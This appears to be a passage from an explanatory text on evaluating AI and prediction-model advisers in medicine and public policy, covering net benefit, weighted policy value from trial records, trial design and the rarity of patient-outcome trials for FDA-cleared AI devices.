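Net benefit accounts for the effect of treatment only through the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

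Researchers can calculate net benefit without observing anyone who took the drug. Even if the drug did nothing, the model's net benefit at the chosen threshold would be just as high. The formula also counts every treated person who would have had a heart attack without the drug as an equal success, including those the drug can't help.

This can matter even when the average effect is right. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of equal size, with half the people in each group ill. Treating an ill person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. Unnecessary treatment takes away 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the threshold is 6.25% in both. The model finds 90% of the ill people in the first group and 98% in the second.

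| | Net benefit, both groups | Average quality of life, group 1 | Average quality of life, group 2 | Average, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 0.4693 | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 |
| Treat everyone | 0.4667 | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 |

The model has the higher net benefit, but treating everyone gives a slightly better quality of life. The model misses more people in the group that gains more from treatment, and net benefit weights every missed case equally. The difference is tiny, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank the options differently. Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a model has a higher net benefit than the alternative in some groups and a lower one in others, which would be a warning sign.

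### Policy value from randomised records

Records from a trial of a treatment can show how well a model's advice would have worked. As in the study of reminders for students, researchers look only at people whose randomly assigned treatment matched the advice, which van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest doing for medical models too. A simple average of these people's outcomes is enough if every patient had an equal chance of each treatment. Otherwise, each matching patient needs a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received:

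policy value = (1/n) × the sum, over matching patients, of outcome / probability of the treatment received.

Suppose a trial gave a drug to 80% of its 1,000 patients, chosen at random. Half of the patients were severely ill and half mildly ill. A model recommends the drug only for severe cases. (These numbers are invented.)

| Patients | Treatment received | Recovered | Matches the advice? | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
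|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 240 of 400 | Yes | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 300 |
| Severe | No drug | 40 of 100 | No | – | – |
| Mild | Drug | 320 of 400 | No | – | – |
| Mild | No drug | 85 of 100 | Yes | 1/0.2 = 5 | 425 |

The weighted recoveries add up to 725, so the policy value is 72.5%. Giving everyone the drug has a value of 70%, so the advice is an improvement. Without the weights, the recovery rate among matching patients is 325 out of 500, or 65%, and the advice would seem to do harm. The unweighted figure is too low because the matching patients include four severe cases for every mild one.

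The estimate becomes unstable when the records contain few examples of a recommended action. If only 2% of patients had gone without the drug, the records would include just ten mild cases without it, each with a weight of 50. One more recovery among those ten would raise the estimate by 5 points, twice the model's advantage over giving everyone the drug. If every mild case had received the drug, the records could not be used to evaluate the advice.

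With ordinary records, researchers have to estimate the probability of each treatment, so unrecorded reasons for a decision can bias the result, as they can bias forecasts under intervention.

Policy value also assumes that people follow the advice. If doctors in the example still gave the drug to half of the mild cases, the recovery rate would be 71.25% instead of 72.5%. Measuring how often people follow the advice requires a trial of the adviser itself.

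### What should a trial randomise?

A trial can randomise access to an adviser by case, by the person making decisions or by site.

| Unit | Earlier example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Risk scores for the judge in Dane County | Compares decisions by the same person | The person may apply what they learn from the advice to cases without it |
| Decision maker | Treatment advice in Kenya | Each person works in one way throughout | Colleagues may share the advice |
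| Site or hospital unit | Alerts from nursing records | Includes effects on teamwork and workload | Usually has few units to compare |

Randomising by clinician or site requires more patients, because patients treated by the same people tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees m patients whose outcomes have correlation r, the trial needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many patients. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about three times as many.

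The extra patients may be worth recruiting if people compete for limited help. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial. The programme had limited staff, so patients waited longer for help when more people enrolled. Randomising individual patients within one clinic could hide this problem, because patients with and without the adviser would share the same overworked staff.

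Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that randomising clinicians' access to the adviser tests whether it helps, but doesn't directly test its forecasts for each treatment. Clinicians still choose the treatments, so patients who get one treatment may differ from those who get another. The best way to check those forecasts is a trial that randomises the treatments themselves.

### The outcome should be the decision maker's goal

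A trial can lead to the wrong conclusion if it measures something other than what the decision maker wants. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. It seemed equally well calibrated for Black and White patients when researchers judged it by healthcare costs. But Black patients had lower costs than White patients with similar health needs because they faced barriers to getting care. More direct measures of health revealed large racial disparities.

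Staff can also change their behaviour to improve a measured outcome. Liu and colleagues warn that hospitals ranked by their patients' results may avoid high-risk patients instead of improving care.

Even survival alone may not be the right outcome to measure. Suppose an adviser raises survival by 2 percentage points but causes serious side effects in 10 more patients per hundred. A patient who considers the side effects a tenth as bad as death has a net gain of 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, while one who considers them three tenths as bad has a net loss of 1 point. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients what matters to them and including their answers in the analysis.

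### Experiments without a right answer

Many researchers test AI advice in short experiments in which participants make hypothetical decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that such an experiment cannot show that people decide badly unless a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision. Participants need to know which actions are available, how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about how the AI's predictions relate to outcomes to identify the best one.

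One review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to support that conclusion in at least one version of the experiment.

In one of their examples, participants choose whether to book a flight that might be delayed. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a delay, and the researchers deduct 100 points for booking a delayed flight and 20 for rejecting a punctual one. Booking loses an average of 30 points and rejecting loses an average of 14, so rejecting the flight is the better choice. But participants who don't know about the penalties might reasonably assume that both mistakes are equally bad and book it. The researchers would then mistake a difference in goals for poor judgement.

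The same problem arises if researchers pay participants by one scoring rule and evaluate them by another. Judging each decision by its outcome is also misleading, since someone who takes an umbrella when rain is likely has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

### How many medical devices have had such tests?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

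| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome. Most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which doesn't require a new trial.

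These counts probably miss some evidence. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which didn't open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison with devices that don't use AI. On the other hand, they classified four of the 34 trials as retrospective, so the number of truly prospective ones may be lower. An earlier audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of randomised trials for only six of 691 devices. Although the exact numbers are uncertain, public evidence of benefits to patients is clearly rare.

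The number of devices is still growing. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts it at about 1,600 by September 2026.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers test a device first on past data from varied groups of patients, then in a study of at least 500 patients in real clinics, and finally in trials at several sites with at least 2,000 patients. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. A trial of 2,000 could detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, but detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 20,000.

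### Prediction systems as interventions

In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed that public bodies evaluate a prediction system as a change in policy. An evaluation would cover the forecasts, the decisions staff make with them and the results for the people affected. It would also compare the system with other ways of spending the money, including simple rules and more help for everyone.

For example, suppose tutoring lets 5% of the students who receive it graduate when they otherwise would not have. With 100 places, that is five extra graduates. A better model might raise the rate to 6%, for six extra graduates, but paying for 30 more places without the model would produce 6.5. (These numbers are invented.)

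The proposal allows for different levels of evidence. An agency could first estimate policy value from past records, then randomise which staff have access to the system. If it can't randomise access, it could compare people just above and just below a cutoff, or results before and after the system was introduced.

Testing the accuracy of risk scores does not reveal how judges will respond to them, as Liu and colleagues illustrate with Kentucky. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider risk scores and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without financial conditions unless the judges gave a reason not to. A before-and-after study by Albright found that judges became more lenient overall, but that White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same risk level.

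The main difficulties in testing a system are practical. The effects of public programmes are often small, so trials need many people, and some experiments would be unethical. Staff may also pay more attention to a system while researchers are studying it. Officials who disagree about a programme's goals will disagree about whether it worked. But an agency that adopts a system without testing it also faces these problems, and would know even less about whether the system helps.

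### Are trials too slow for AI?

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version of a device may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The Kenyan trial tested advice from GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. A newer model might give better advice, and clinicians might follow it more or less often, so the trial's result doesn't automatically apply to it.

This objection is strongest for language models that developers replace every few months, and much weaker for simple risk scores, which can stay the same for years. Even for language models, a trial also tests things that change more slowly, such as whether staff have time to read the advice and whether the clinic can provide the recommended treatment.

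One response is to monitor devices once hospitals are using them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to do this. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Monitoring can catch a sudden failure, but without a comparison group it can't show that a device is helping.

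Developers can also use existing randomised records to estimate the policy value of each new version's advice, as long as the treatments haven't changed. Hospitals can keep hiding the advice in a small random share of cases, which provides a comparison group for every version.

A trial comparing two versions of an adviser can include only the cases where their advice differs. Suppose treatment fails in 20% of cases with the old version, and the new version gives different advice in 5% of cases, lowering the failure rate in those cases from 20% to 15%. A trial of all patients would need about 800,000 of them to detect the overall fall from 20% to 19.75%. A trial of only the cases where the advice differs would need about 1,800 patients, whom a hospital system could find in 36,000 visits. Such a trial can show that the new version is better than the old one, but not that either is better than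 having no adviser.
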